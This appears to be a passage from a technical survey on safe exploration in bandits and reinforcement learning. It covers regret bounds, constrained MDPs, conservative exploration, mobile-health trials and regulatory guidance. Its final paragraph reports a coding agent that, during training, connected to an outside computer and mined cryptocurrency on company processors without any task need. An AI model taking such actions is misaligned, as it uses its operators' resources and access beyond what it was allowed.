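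They call such a result a *distributional regret bound*. It does for δ what uniform-PAC does for ε, since the designers don't choose δ in advance and one run of the algorithm satisfies the whole range of limits. Their algorithm, EQO+, uses the bonus

min( c₁/n, c₂/√n ),

and for this result they use only the first part, with a constant c₁. With A options and a run of known length T, the regret is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

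σ²T ln(4/δ)/c₁ + 1.5 c₁A + (the sum of the options' gaps).

The first term accounts for bad luck with the best option. Its score may fall below its true value by at most σ² ln(4/δ)/(2c₁), so a larger c₁ gives more protection. The second term comes from the imaginary recoveries, which the learner has to rule out separately for each inferior option. Choosing c₁ = σ√(T/A) balances the two terms and gives the rate √(AT) × ln(1/δ).

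For the example clinic with a million patients, c₁ is about 289, and the bound allows the following losses.

| Share of clinics that may exceed the limit | Limit on lost recoveries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 9,100 |
| 1 in a million | 14,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 20,400 |

Each tenfold reduction in δ raises the limit by about 2,000 recoveries. The learner from Theorem 2(d), which loses 500,000 recoveries in one clinic in twenty, violates the bound by a wide margin. The bound allows even the smaller loss of 50,000, from keeping everyone on standard care, in fewer than one clinic in 10^23. No criterion with a fixed δ can exclude either failure. Averaging the limit over all values of δ also bounds the expected regret at about 3,400 recoveries.

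This protection need not make ordinary runs much worse. The next table gives outcome counts over a million patients, again assuming that the observed success rates equal the true ones. The second row uses the three-treatment version of Simchi-Levi and colleagues' bonus, with η = 4.

| | Patients on the worst treatment | Patients on standard care | Recoveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB with the usual bonus | 110 | 9,000 | 500 |
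| UCB with about 2,150 imaginary recoveries | 4,300 | 39,900 | 4,100 |
| EQO+ with 289 imaginary recoveries | 580 | 5,700 | 580 |

EQO+ loses only slightly more recoveries than UCB in total, but it gives the worst treatment to five times as many people. Its bonus of c/n leads to a loss of about c recoveries for each inferior treatment, whether that treatment is slightly worse or terrible. UCB loses far fewer recoveries in detecting a terrible treatment.

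The second part of the bonus, c₂/√n, can restore logarithmic regret on fixed problems. Lee and Oh show that combining both parts gives a logarithmic rate and the best worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors. However, the limit then grows as a power of 1/δ, and the heavy tail returns.

For multi-step tasks, Khodadadian and Moharrami had already bounded the tail of the regret for a UCBVI-type algorithm with an enlarged bonus in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Lee and Oh criticize that bound as loose, partly because it grows with H⁶. Their own bound grows as V√(SAT), ignoring logarithms, plus a term of order VS²A, where V is the largest possible return. With ten states, five actions, ten steps and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible loss for more than eight million episodes.

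Lee and Oh describe the remaining √(ln T) factor in their expected regret as the sharpest for worst-case optimal algorithms of this kind. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), which appeared a few months later, aims to remove that factor. It attributes the extra logarithm in UCBVI-type algorithms to bonuses large enough to be valid in every episode at once.

### Single patients under a distributional bound

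A distributional bound limits a sum, so it doesn't restrict any single episode. The limit of 5,100 lost recoveries would allow 10,200 patients to get the worst treatment, and they could be the last 10,200. EQO+ doesn't make all its mistakes at the end, but it does make some late. If the observed rates stay equal to the true ones, the worst treatment's score is 0.7003 after 577 patients have received it. The best treatment's score falls to that level only after about 951,000 patients have received it, so one more person gets the worst treatment around patient 957,000 of the planned million.

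In a run without a planned end, an algorithm with a distributional bound at a √T rate cannot also have a ULI guarantee with a shrinking limit. The distributional bound implies sublinear expected regret at every T, and by Theorem 1 no algorithm can combine that with a finite PAC bound for small ε. The number of imaginary recoveries has to grow roughly as √T, and so does the number of patients on the worst treatment. Each tenfold increase in T then multiplies the number of those patients by about three, whereas UCB adds only about 18.

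With a planned end, a clinic can have both kinds of protection. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove their results for UCB and also for successive elimination, which never returns to a treatment it has dropped. In a typical run of a million patients with their three-treatment bonus, the clinic drops the worst treatment at about patient 25,800, after about 8,600 people have received it. With the usual bonus and the same η, about 220 people receive it before the clinic drops it.

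## Safety constraints and comparison with existing practice

The guarantees so far measure how far a learner is from the best policy. A clinic may also want to keep a particular harm, such as kidney damage, below a fixed limit, or to keep patients doing about as well as they did before it started using the learner. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes a limit on harm, which restricts the policies that can count as best, from a comparison with existing practice, which restricts how the learner may behave while it learns.

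### A separate limit on harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more safety scores to the usual reward. A policy is *feasible* if its expected total safety score over an episode is at least a threshold c. The learner looks for the feasible policy with the highest return. The optimality gap is the return of the best feasible policy minus the return of the policy being evaluated, so an infeasible policy can have a negative gap.

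Suppose the best treatment in the example clinic damages the kidneys of 10 percent of patients, the other two treatments never do, and the clinic accepts a risk of at most 5 percent. The safety score is 1 for a patient with undamaged kidneys and 0 otherwise, and c is 0.95. Giving everyone the best treatment is not feasible. But a policy may be random, and the best feasible one gives each patient either the best treatment or standard care with equal probability. Its risk is 5 percent and its success rate is 0.675.

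The *violation* in episode k is

v_k = c − (expected safety score of the policy used in episode k).

The violation v_t is positive for an unsafe policy and negative for one that is safer than required. The obvious counterpart of regret is the sum v_1 + … + v_T. Suppose the learner gives the best treatment to odd-numbered patients and standard care to even-numbered ones. The violations then alternate between 0.05 and −0.05, and the gaps alternate between −0.025 and 0.025. Both sums return to zero after every second patient, although half the patients face twice the permitted risk.

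A stricter sum leaves out the negative terms:

max(0, v_1) + max(0, v_2) + … + max(0, v_T).

The table compares the two policies over 1,000 patients.

| | Alternating treatments | Coin toss for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of violations | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter sum | 25 | 0 |
| Expected cases of kidney damage | 50 | 50 |

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls the stricter sum *strong regret* and defines it the same way for the gaps. Müller and colleagues point out that driving a vehicle very cautiously in one episode doesn't make up for crashing it into a wall in the previous episode.

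In the clinic, though, the stricter sum changes only how the risk is shared. The coin toss harms as many patients as alternation does, but it satisfies the constraint because the constraint applies to the policy before the coin lands. If the clinic thinks that nobody should get a treatment with a 10 percent risk, it has to apply the limit to each treatment, and standard care is then the best option left.

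### Why common algorithms alternate

Cancellation is a side effect of *primal-dual* algorithms, the most popular way to solve constrained problems. These algorithms search for a policy that maximizes the reward minus the harm it causes, with the harm multiplied by a weight λ. After each episode, they raise λ if the policy was unsafe and lower it if the policy was safer than necessary.

In the clinic, the best treatment gains 0.05 recoveries per patient and causes 0.10 cases of kidney damage, so it is the better choice while the penalty is below 0.5 recoveries per case. Above that, standard care is better. Suppose the clinic already knows these rates, and the penalty starts at zero and changes by a tenth of the violation after each patient. About the first 100 patients get the best treatment, which raises the penalty to 0.5. After that, the penalty rises with each patient on the best treatment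 and falls with each patient on standard care, so the clinic alternates between the two forever. Its policy never settles on the ideal coin toss, although the average of its policies is that coin toss.

Müller and colleagues stop the oscillation by adding two small terms, both multiplied by a constant τ. One rewards the policy for being random, so its probabilities change gradually with the penalty weight λ instead of jumping from one treatment to the other. The other keeps pulling λ towards zero. Together they let the clinic settle close to the coin toss, but they also leave a permanent violation of about τλ, because some excess harm must remain to balance the pull on λ. With τ = 0.001 and λ near 0.5, the clinic's risk would settle at 5.05 percent.

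### Guarantees that rule out cancellation

For tabular tasks with unknown transitions, Müller and colleagues prove that both forms of strong regret grow no faster than K^0.93, where K is the planned number of episodes. This was the first such result for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. The share of episodes with a violation above any fixed ε therefore approaches zero as K grows.

The algorithm's average violation over K episodes shrinks very slowly, as K^(−0.07), so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already achieved the usual rate, in which total violation grows as √K, but its method needs much more computation. Methods based on linear programming, which solve for a whole policy at once, also achieve √K. Researchers still prefer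 primal-dual algorithms for large problems because these algorithms combine easily with neural networks.

In simulations on a random task with five states, five actions and five steps, the standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the new algorithm's oscillations died down. The standard algorithm looked better when measured by the weaker sum. Müller and colleagues designed the task so that reward and safety conflicted, because otherwise a learner can easily satisfy the constraint without oscillating. They also chose the settings by trial and error, because the theorem's settings would have needed too many episodes to show a benefit.

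*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends uniform-PAC to constrained problems. It bounds the number of constraint violations above ε as well as the number of gaps above ε, so an unsafe policy with a high return counts as an error even though its gap is negative.

Besides the stabilizing terms, their algorithm uses confidence widths like UBEV's, which don't grow while an action goes untried. It also shrinks τ over the run so that the leftover violation disappears. In an experiment on a random task with 30 states, the algorithm oscillated without the stabilizing terms and settled on a slightly wrong policy with a fixed τ.

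The bound on the number of errors grows as ε^(−7) and also depends on the *safety margin*, the amount by which the safest policy exceeds the threshold. For ten states, five actions, ten steps, one constraint, a safety margin of 1 and ε = 1, the bound is about 10^31 episodes before constants and logarithms. Halving the margin multiplies this by 128. The theorem establishes that the violations shrink to zero, but it doesn't give a clinic a useful estimate of when. Like any uniform-PAC bound, it also allows violations to occur late, and Kitamura and colleagues say that their algorithm may violate constraints while it explores.

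In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) address tasks too large for a table. They assume either that rewards, safety scores and transitions are weighted sums of known features, or that a more general class of functions can represent the values the learner needs. After a planned number of episodes, the final policy's optimality gap and constraint violation are each at most about ε.

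In the tabular case, Tran and colleagues reduce the required number of episodes from order ε^(−14), which the analysis by Müller and colleagues implies, to order ε^(−6). Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 64 instead of 16,384. The improvement comes mainly from a better bound on the leftover violation. In the earlier proof, the upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier grew as 1/ε, so τ had to be as small as ε². Tran and colleagues keep this limit fixed and show that the leftover violation is then proportional to τ, so τ only needs to be about as small as ε.

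Even so, with ten features, ten steps, and both ε and the safety margin close to 1, their bound for the feature-based setting is about 10^19 episodes. The exponent of ε is still far from the −2 in the lower bound. Kitamura and colleagues list a linear-programming method for tabular tasks, Online-CRL, that achieves ε^(−2), though it stops learning once it has found a good enough policy.

For large problems, the learner also has to store its policy in a compressed form, and each update loses some accuracy. In a task with ten steps, a return of at most 10 and a safety margin of 1, an error of one in a million per update adds about 0.46, ignoring constants, to the guaranteed bounds on the gap and violation.

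This guarantee is also weaker than the uniform last-iterate criterion for unconstrained tasks, which limits the gap in every episode. Tran and colleagues bound the gap only for the last policy of the run. That suits a robot that trains in a simulator and is then deployed with its final policy, but in a clinic it would leave everyone treated during the run unprotected.

### Spending a surplus over existing practice

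A clinic that can't wait for a learner to become safe may prefer to compare it with standard care from the start. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, proposed a rule of this kind for a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any time. After every round t, the learner's total expected reward must satisfy

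μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where μ(s) is the expected reward of the option chosen in round s, μ₀ is that of the default option, and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose.

With α = 0.1 and standard care as the default, the example clinic must average at least 0.585 recoveries per patient. Each patient on standard care adds 0.65 − 0.585 = 0.065 to a surplus, and each patient on the worst treatment uses up 0.585 − 0.20 = 0.385. After 1,000 patients on standard care, the surplus is 65, so the clinic could give the next 168 patients the worst treatment and still meet the constraint.

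The surplus has no upper limit, so the better a clinic has done, the longer it may give bad treatment afterward. A clinic that has given a million patients the best treatment has a surplus of 115,000 and could then give the worst treatment to almost 300,000 patients in a row without breaking the rule.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, behaves much better than this. Before each patient, it finds the treatment that UCB would choose and calculates a pessimistic estimate of the surplus after using it. If the estimate is zero or more, the clinic uses that treatment, and otherwise it gives standard care. An untested treatment might never work, so trying it could reduce the surplus by 0.585. The first nine patients therefore get standard care, and the tenth gets an untested treatment. Over a million patients with δ = 0.05, the proof bounds the number given the worst treatment at about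 1,450.

Ignoring logarithms, the rule's regret grows as √(AT) + A/(αμ₀), where A is the number of options. The second term is the extra regret caused by caution, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this order in the worst case. In the clinic, their bound on this extra regret is about 9,200 lost recoveries over a million patients, compared with 50,000 if everyone stayed on standard care. The extra regret comes entirely from patients who get standard care while the clinic rebuilds its surplus. A simpler plan is to build up a large surplus first and then run ordinary UCB, but this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is about 15 here.

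Like regret, a criterion that adds up results suits a company better than a clinic, because the recoveries of earlier patients don't help the 168 who get the worst treatment.

### The same rule for longer tasks

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to tasks with many steps. They first had to decide what to compare. A rule about actual rewards would be the most natural, since patients care about actual recoveries, but bad luck can break it even if the learner always chooses the best treatment. The first patient may fail to recover on the best treatment when standard care would have worked. If the two outcomes are independent, this happens with probability 0.30 × 0.65, or about one time in five. The rule would need slack that grows as √t to allow for such luck.

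The obstacle partly disappears if the default option always gives the same known reward. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee about actual rewards for this case, even when the other options' rewards change arbitrarily. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also covers constraints on actual rewards in several kinds of bandit problem, and there the constraints add an amount of regret that doesn't grow with T.

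Garcelon and colleagues base the constraint on the expected returns of the policies the learner has used. In episodic tasks, the sum of these returns after k episodes must be at least (1 − α) × k times the baseline's return. This is the bandit rule with returns in place of rewards, so it also lets surplus returns from earlier episodes offset lower returns in later ones.

In a task without episodes, an experiment can leave the learner in a state where even the baseline does badly, so going back to the baseline may not rebuild the surplus at once. To bound this loss, Garcelon and colleagues assume that *every* policy eventually leads from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible harm and is stronger than the usual assumption that, for each pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. The proved bound on the number of steps spent on the baseline grows as √T, whereas in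 tasks with episodes the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. Regret is of order √T in both cases. In a simulated inventory problem, their algorithm never broke the rule, while the same algorithm without the safeguard often broke it early on.

### Rules that bind for every patient

Under a *stage-wise* rule, surplus reward from earlier rounds cannot offset a poor choice later. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires the expected reward in each round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's reward in that round. In the example clinic, every patient's treatment must then work with probability at least 0.585, which rules out the worst treatment.

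But the clinic doesn't know at the start which treatment is the worst. If the three treatments have nothing in common, the clinic learns nothing about the other two from giving standard care. It can never establish that either is safe to try, so it has to keep everyone on standard care.

Linear bandits avoid this deadlock because their options form a continuous range and the expected reward is a weighted sum of an option's features. Suppose the options are doses of one drug, the standard dose is 100 mg, and the clinic knows that each milligram changes the success rate by at most 0.005. Any dose between 87 and 113 mg then works with probability at least 0.585. By trying doses in this range, the clinic can estimate how the success rate changes with the dose. As the estimate becomes more precise, the clinic can try doses further from 100 mg. The limit on each milligram's effect resembles the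 assumption behind asking for help, that similar situations carry similar risks. Learning is slow at first because small changes in dose have small effects, which take many patients to detect.

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the rule to several learners, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) to several related tasks. The 2026 paper assumes that the learner knows both the baseline action and its reward in every round.

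In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) study multi-step tasks and require the return to stay above a threshold in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run. The threshold is the baseline's return minus κ, the loss that the designers will tolerate. At each step, their algorithm, StepMix, randomly follows either the baseline or an optimistic policy. It follows the optimistic policy more often as the data show that this is safe.

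This works even for unrelated treatments. The clinic can give an untested treatment with probability 0.1 and standard care otherwise. Even if the new treatment never works, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, so the policy satisfies the rule from the first patient. Conservative UCB also tries an untested treatment on about one patient in ten at first, but the tenth patient is certain to get it, whereas the mixture gives every patient the same chance. As with the coin toss for kidney damage, however, the guarantee applies to the policy before the draw, and a patient who draws the worst treatment still recovers with probability 0.20.

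Ignoring logarithms, the regret of StepMix after K episodes is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/κ²,

where Δ₀ is the baseline's own optimality gap. The first term is the best possible rate without any safety rule, and the second doesn't grow with K. With ten states, five actions, ten steps, κ = 1, Δ₀ = 1 and a million episodes, the terms are about 224,000 and 50,000. A strict rule for every episode therefore need not cost much more than a cumulative one, at least in tabular tasks.

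The regret bound is larger when the limit is on a separate harm. Li and colleagues compare StepMix with DOPE, a 2022 algorithm that can keep any safety score above its threshold in every episode. DOPE's regret bound grows as √(H⁶S²AK)/κ, where κ is now the safety margin. For the same task, the bound is about 22 million after a million episodes, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10 million.

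### Safety from the first episode

StepMix and DOPE guarantee safety from the first episode with probability 1 − δ, but only if the designers supply a policy they know to be safe. Müller and colleagues explain that a learner without such knowledge can't avoid violations, because it can find out that an action is unsafe only by trying it.

Li and colleagues show that when the learner isn't given a safe policy, StepMix can extract an approximately safe baseline from old records, if there are enough of them and the policy that produced them was safe. StepMix also doesn't require the baseline's exact return, but the designers have to choose a threshold that the baseline exceeds. If standard care has become less effective since the clinic collected its records, the threshold may be too high, and even the first patient's treatment may violate it.

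Safe exploration also requires allowing the learner to do somewhat worse than the baseline. With α = 0, the example clinic could never try an untested treatment, because using it with any probability might lower the success rate. With α = 0.01, the clinic could try one on about one patient in a hundred, and the second term in StepMix's regret would be a hundred times as large as with α = 0.1.

The limit on kidney damage may be the tighter one. If an untested drug might damage every patient's kidneys, and standard care damages none, a 5 percent limit lets the clinic give the drug to at most one patient in twenty, chosen at random. The clinic would meet the limit from the first day even if the drug harmed every patient who received it.

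## Judging a high-stakes deployment by these criteria

The closest real cases to the example clinic are phone apps that learn, during a clinical trial, when to send people a health prompt. The statistician Susan Murphy's group has run several such trials with partners in medicine. A badly timed prompt is annoying, which is less serious than the injury a badly chosen drug can cause in the clinic. But these trials run reinforcement learning on real people, and their designers have published how they did it.

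### Two trials that learned in use

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm for the second version of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk more. This version is a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. At each decision, the app either sends a suggestion to walk or sends nothing, and the reward is the logarithm of the participant's step count over the next 30 minutes. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a linear model of how much a suggestion helps in the current situation. Frequent suggestions may work at first but wear people out over time, so the algorithm requires a larger expected benefit before sending another to someone who has recently had many.

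Oralytics prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. It also uses Thompson sampling with a linear model. Its reward is brushing quality minus a penalty for prompts that may make later prompts less effective. The table gives the main facts about HeartSteps from *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) and about Oralytics from *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

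| | HeartSteps | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 79, of whom 72 had usable data |
| Decisions per participant | 5 a day, 450 in 90 days | 2 a day, 140 in 70 days |
| Policy update | every night | every Sunday |
| Data behind each policy | the participant's own, plus estimates from an earlier trial | all participants' |

Published accounts of HeartSteps differ on how many participants it had. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists 59 for the second version, 60 for the third and 79 for the fourth.

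Oralytics had three fallback rules. Every morning, the system sent each phone a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could follow its last schedule. If the system couldn't compute a schedule, it decided each prompt by a coin toss. If new data were missing or malformed, the algorithm didn't learn from them. All three rules were used. The log lists seven incidents over ten months, and on four days a server failure left 23 or 24 participants on their old schedules.

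*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) ranks the problems the team monitored by severity. The most serious alarms were for a participant receiving too many or too few prompts and for failures to save data. Problems that only kept the algorithm from learning or personalizing were less urgent, because the fallback rules covered them. The lowest level was for problems the team only had to record for later analysis. Staff also checked the number of prompts per participant every day. A computer or a staff member can observe all of these, unlike an optimality gap.

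### Why neither trial relied on a formal guarantee

Neither team claimed a PAC, regret or last-iterate bound for the algorithm it deployed. Liao and colleagues cite theoretical results for earlier algorithms as a reason to build on them, but then changed the algorithm to cope with noise and fatigue. Ghosh and colleagues call a regret guarantee useful but "not verifiable in practice", because nobody knows the best policy to compare with. They add that an algorithm with a good bound may still do badly on the real problem, for example because the model is wrong, the data are noisy or there are too few decisions.

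Suppose HeartSteps had used successive elimination on its two options, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no dependence on context and δ = 0.05. After 450 decisions, the proved ULI limit on the gap is 1.04. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the limit would have ruled out nothing for any participant. Pooling data across participants lowers the limit to 0.24 after about 11,000 decisions, the total in Oralytics, but only if all participants respond alike.

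Both teams also made a design choice that conflicts with most of the criteria. The HeartSteps algorithm analyzed by Ghosh and colleagues never sends a suggestion with probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, although Liao and colleagues give the range as 0.1 to 0.8. *reBandit* (2024), which describes the algorithm for a trial on reducing cannabis use, also sets a range of 0.2 to 0.8. With that range, if a suggestion does a participant no good, the algorithm still sends one at a fifth of all decisions, about 90 times in 450. The policy's gap never falls below a fifth of the difference between the two options. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and for any ε below that minimum gap, it keeps making ε-errors indefinitely. The results could be better only if the algorithm were compared with the best policy *within* the permitted range.

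The teams accepted this loss to get useful data. If an algorithm almost never takes an action in some situation, researchers can't later estimate what that action would have done there. Continued randomness also lets the algorithm detect when people change. In the HeartSteps pilot, one participant's estimated benefit from suggestions fell below zero, but the algorithm kept sending them with probability 0.2 to 0.4. Liao and colleagues concluded that this was probably too much.

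The teams used simulations instead of a theorem, both to compare designs before the trial and to check afterward whether the algorithm had learned anything. Ghosh and colleagues found 18 HeartSteps participants, out of 63 with enough data, for whom the algorithm had consistently favored one option. They then simulated the trial 500 times with suggestions that had no effect. About 20 percent of those runs produced at least 18 such participants by chance. The algorithm had consistently favored sending suggestions to 17 participants, which was stronger evidence of learning because no simulated run produced that many.

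Simulations of this kind test whether the algorithm learned, but they don't bound what participants lost while it was learning. For Oralytics, a simulation based on the trial data compared the shared policy with separate policies for each participant. Average brushing quality was slightly better with the shared policy, at 69.7 against 69.4. At the 25th percentile of participants, the scores were 43.05 and 43.02, a difference smaller than the simulation's error. Trella and colleagues concluded that pooling was worthwhile, which is reasonable for an algorithm whose stated goal is the average reward. The simulation is weaker evidence that pooling helped the people who brushed worst.

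### What regulators require

US rules for publicly funded trials already affect how such systems learn. Trella and colleagues explain that trials funded by the National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. The Oralytics team therefore fixed the learning rule before the trial and let only the policy change. The fallback rules served the same purpose, since improvised repairs would have made it hard for others to know what treatment participants had received.

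In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software in medical devices. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize specified future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. A new version must meet the plan's acceptance criteria before release, so the requirement applies to the performance of each *version*, which a manufacturer would normally measure as an average over test cases.

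This is hard to apply to a learner that updates constantly. With 91 participants and an update every night, HeartSteps would produce about 8,000 versions in 90 days. A plan for such a system would have to cover the updating rule and automatic checks on its results. PAC, regret and ULI bounds could be useful because they concern the updating rule. A policy certificate could be one of the automatic checks.

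The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries, released a draft of its E20 guideline on adaptive trials for comment in June 2025. An adaptive trial changes in preplanned ways as results come in, for instance by dropping a dose or altering the share of patients who get each treatment. Dropping a dose is much like elimination, but the draft's statistical goals are to avoid a false conclusion about whether the drug works and to estimate its average effect reliably. A trial can have a false-positive rate of 5 percent and still give thousands of patients an inferior dose. Conversely, a learner with δ = 0.05 could stop using that dose early and leave too little data to estimate its effect reliably.

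Neither document sets a numerical limit on how much each patient may lose compared with the best treatment. Trials protect participants in other ways, including consent, ethics review, safety monitoring and rules about who may receive which treatment. HeartSteps, for instance, never sends a suggestion when its sensors indicate that the participant may be driving. Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have side effects, such as giving a drug, the patient's current state limits which actions the algorithm may choose. Such rules need no data, so they work from the first patient. But they protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated, and they don't rank the permitted actions.

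### Reviewing a dosing system for 5,000 patients

Suppose a company wants to install a learning system in a hospital that expects 5,000 patients. The system uses successive elimination to choose one of three doses of a drug for each patient, and the treatment either works or doesn't. The company submits the ULI guarantee with δ = 0.05. Neither the company nor the reviewer knows the true success rates, which are the same as in the example clinic, with the hospital's standard dose in place of standard care.

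The reviewer should first check what the guarantee limits. Here it limits the gap of the dose each patient receives, not a sum over patients. If the company had submitted a regret bound, the reviewer would have to ask how many patients could bear the whole loss. This ULI limit also implies a regret bound, but that bound is too loose to be useful. Adding up the limits for all 5,000 patients, with each counted as at most 1, gives about 3,300 lost recoveries.

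The proved limit falls below 1, the largest possible gap, at about patient 791, so it rules out nothing for the first 790 patients, or 16 percent of the total. The table compares this limit with the certificates the system could calculate from its own intervals, assuming the observed success rates equal the true ones.

| Patient | Limit proved in advance | Certificate on the best dose | Certificate on the standard dose |
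|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

For the last patient, the limit still permits a dose that works 43 percentage points less often than the best one. The certificates are far more informative, and a reviewer could reasonably require the company to display them.

As in the clinic, the system typically drops the worst dose at about patient 360. It can't tell the other two doses apart within 5,000 patients, so it keeps dividing patients equally between them. The total loss is about 180 recoveries, compared with 250 if the hospital had kept everyone on the standard dose. The system gains about 70 recoveries, but 120 people get a dose that fails four times in five. The company's theorem is correct, but a reviewer might well reject the system on these figures or ask the company to test the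 doses in a conventional trial first.

If the company wants to adjust each patient's dose over ten steps, 5,000 patients are far too few for the tabular ULI limit or ORLC's certificates to be useful, judging by the figures for the ten-state task. A rule that compares the system with existing practice could protect patients from the first day, provided the hospital can supply a policy it knows to be safe.

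The reviewer also has to consider the 5 percent of runs that the guarantee excludes. In such a run, the theorem allows all 5,000 patients to get the worst dose, for a loss of 2,500 recoveries, though successive elimination is very unlikely to do this. Setting δ = 0.0005 cuts the excluded share to 0.05 percent, with a modest loss of protection in the other runs. The first patient with any protection moves from about 791 to about 1,004, and the limit for the last patient rises from 0.43 to 0.48.

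### Checking the assumptions

All these figures depend on assumptions that the hospital may not meet, and a small δ gives no protection if they are false.

The proof assumes that the system learns each patient's result before it treats the next patient. Suppose results take 30 days and ten patients arrive per day. By the time the system has enough results to drop the worst dose, another 300 patients have started treatment, 100 of them on that dose. The reward may also be only a stand-in for better health, like the step counts in HeartSteps, and miss harm that appears years later.

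**An unchanging environment.** HeartSteps gives little reason to assume that the environment will stay the same. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), researchers could no longer detect any effect of the walking suggestions by day 29 of the first trial. In the pilot of the second version, one participant's response began to weaken around July 10, but the algorithm didn't start sending fewer suggestions until about July 16. The participants also differed between trials. Xu and colleagues report that people in the Seattle trials walked most around midday, whereas those in the later trial in Southern California walked most in the morning and late afternoon. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) adds that the technology and the content of the prompts changed between versions. For the dosing system,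 the reviewer should ask how the hospital would notice a change and what would happen next, because restarting the learner would again leave the next 790 patients with no limit.

**Independent episodes.** The 5,000 treatments might go to 1,000 people treated five times each. If each person always responds the same way, the hospital has only 1,000 independent results, and the intervals should be about 2.2 times as wide (√5). Patients on the same ward may also infect one another, so one person's failed treatment affects the next person's result.

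**The correct model.** With three doses and no patient details, the system only has to estimate three success rates. If it adjusts the dose for age, weight and kidney function, it needs a model of how these affect success. Steier warns that applying bounds for linear models to features from an arbitrary neural network can produce misleading confidence. For tasks with several steps, he suggests fitting the model to data from randomly chosen actions and measuring its errors on data not used to fit it. If the errors grow with the number of steps, the model is too simple. HeartSteps is partly protected against this problem because its method estimates the effect of a suggestion correctly even if the model of how much people walk without one is wrong. The model of the effect itself still has to be right.

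A company could answer some of these questions with a simulation of the hospital's patients. Xu and colleagues built such a simulator for HeartSteps. They trained it on activity records from about 1,500 people outside the trials and then on earlier HeartSteps data, and used expert judgment to adjust it for the next group of participants. It reproduced differences between groups of participants better than simpler simulators, but Xu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it leads to better choices of algorithm. A simulator can reveal a bad design before anyone gets hurt, but it can't replace monitoring, because the next group of patients may differ in ways the experts didn't foresee.

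### Agents based on language models

Some harms don't affect the reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team at Alibaba on a large language model coding agent, describes training runs in which the agent opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks required neither. If the reward depends only on whether the agent completes its task, a bound on expected reward doesn't cover such actions, and the gap could be zero in every episode where they occur. A separate limit on harm would help only if the designers had thought to measure this kind. The effects also outlast the episode, because resetting the test environment doesn't undo changes to computers outside it.
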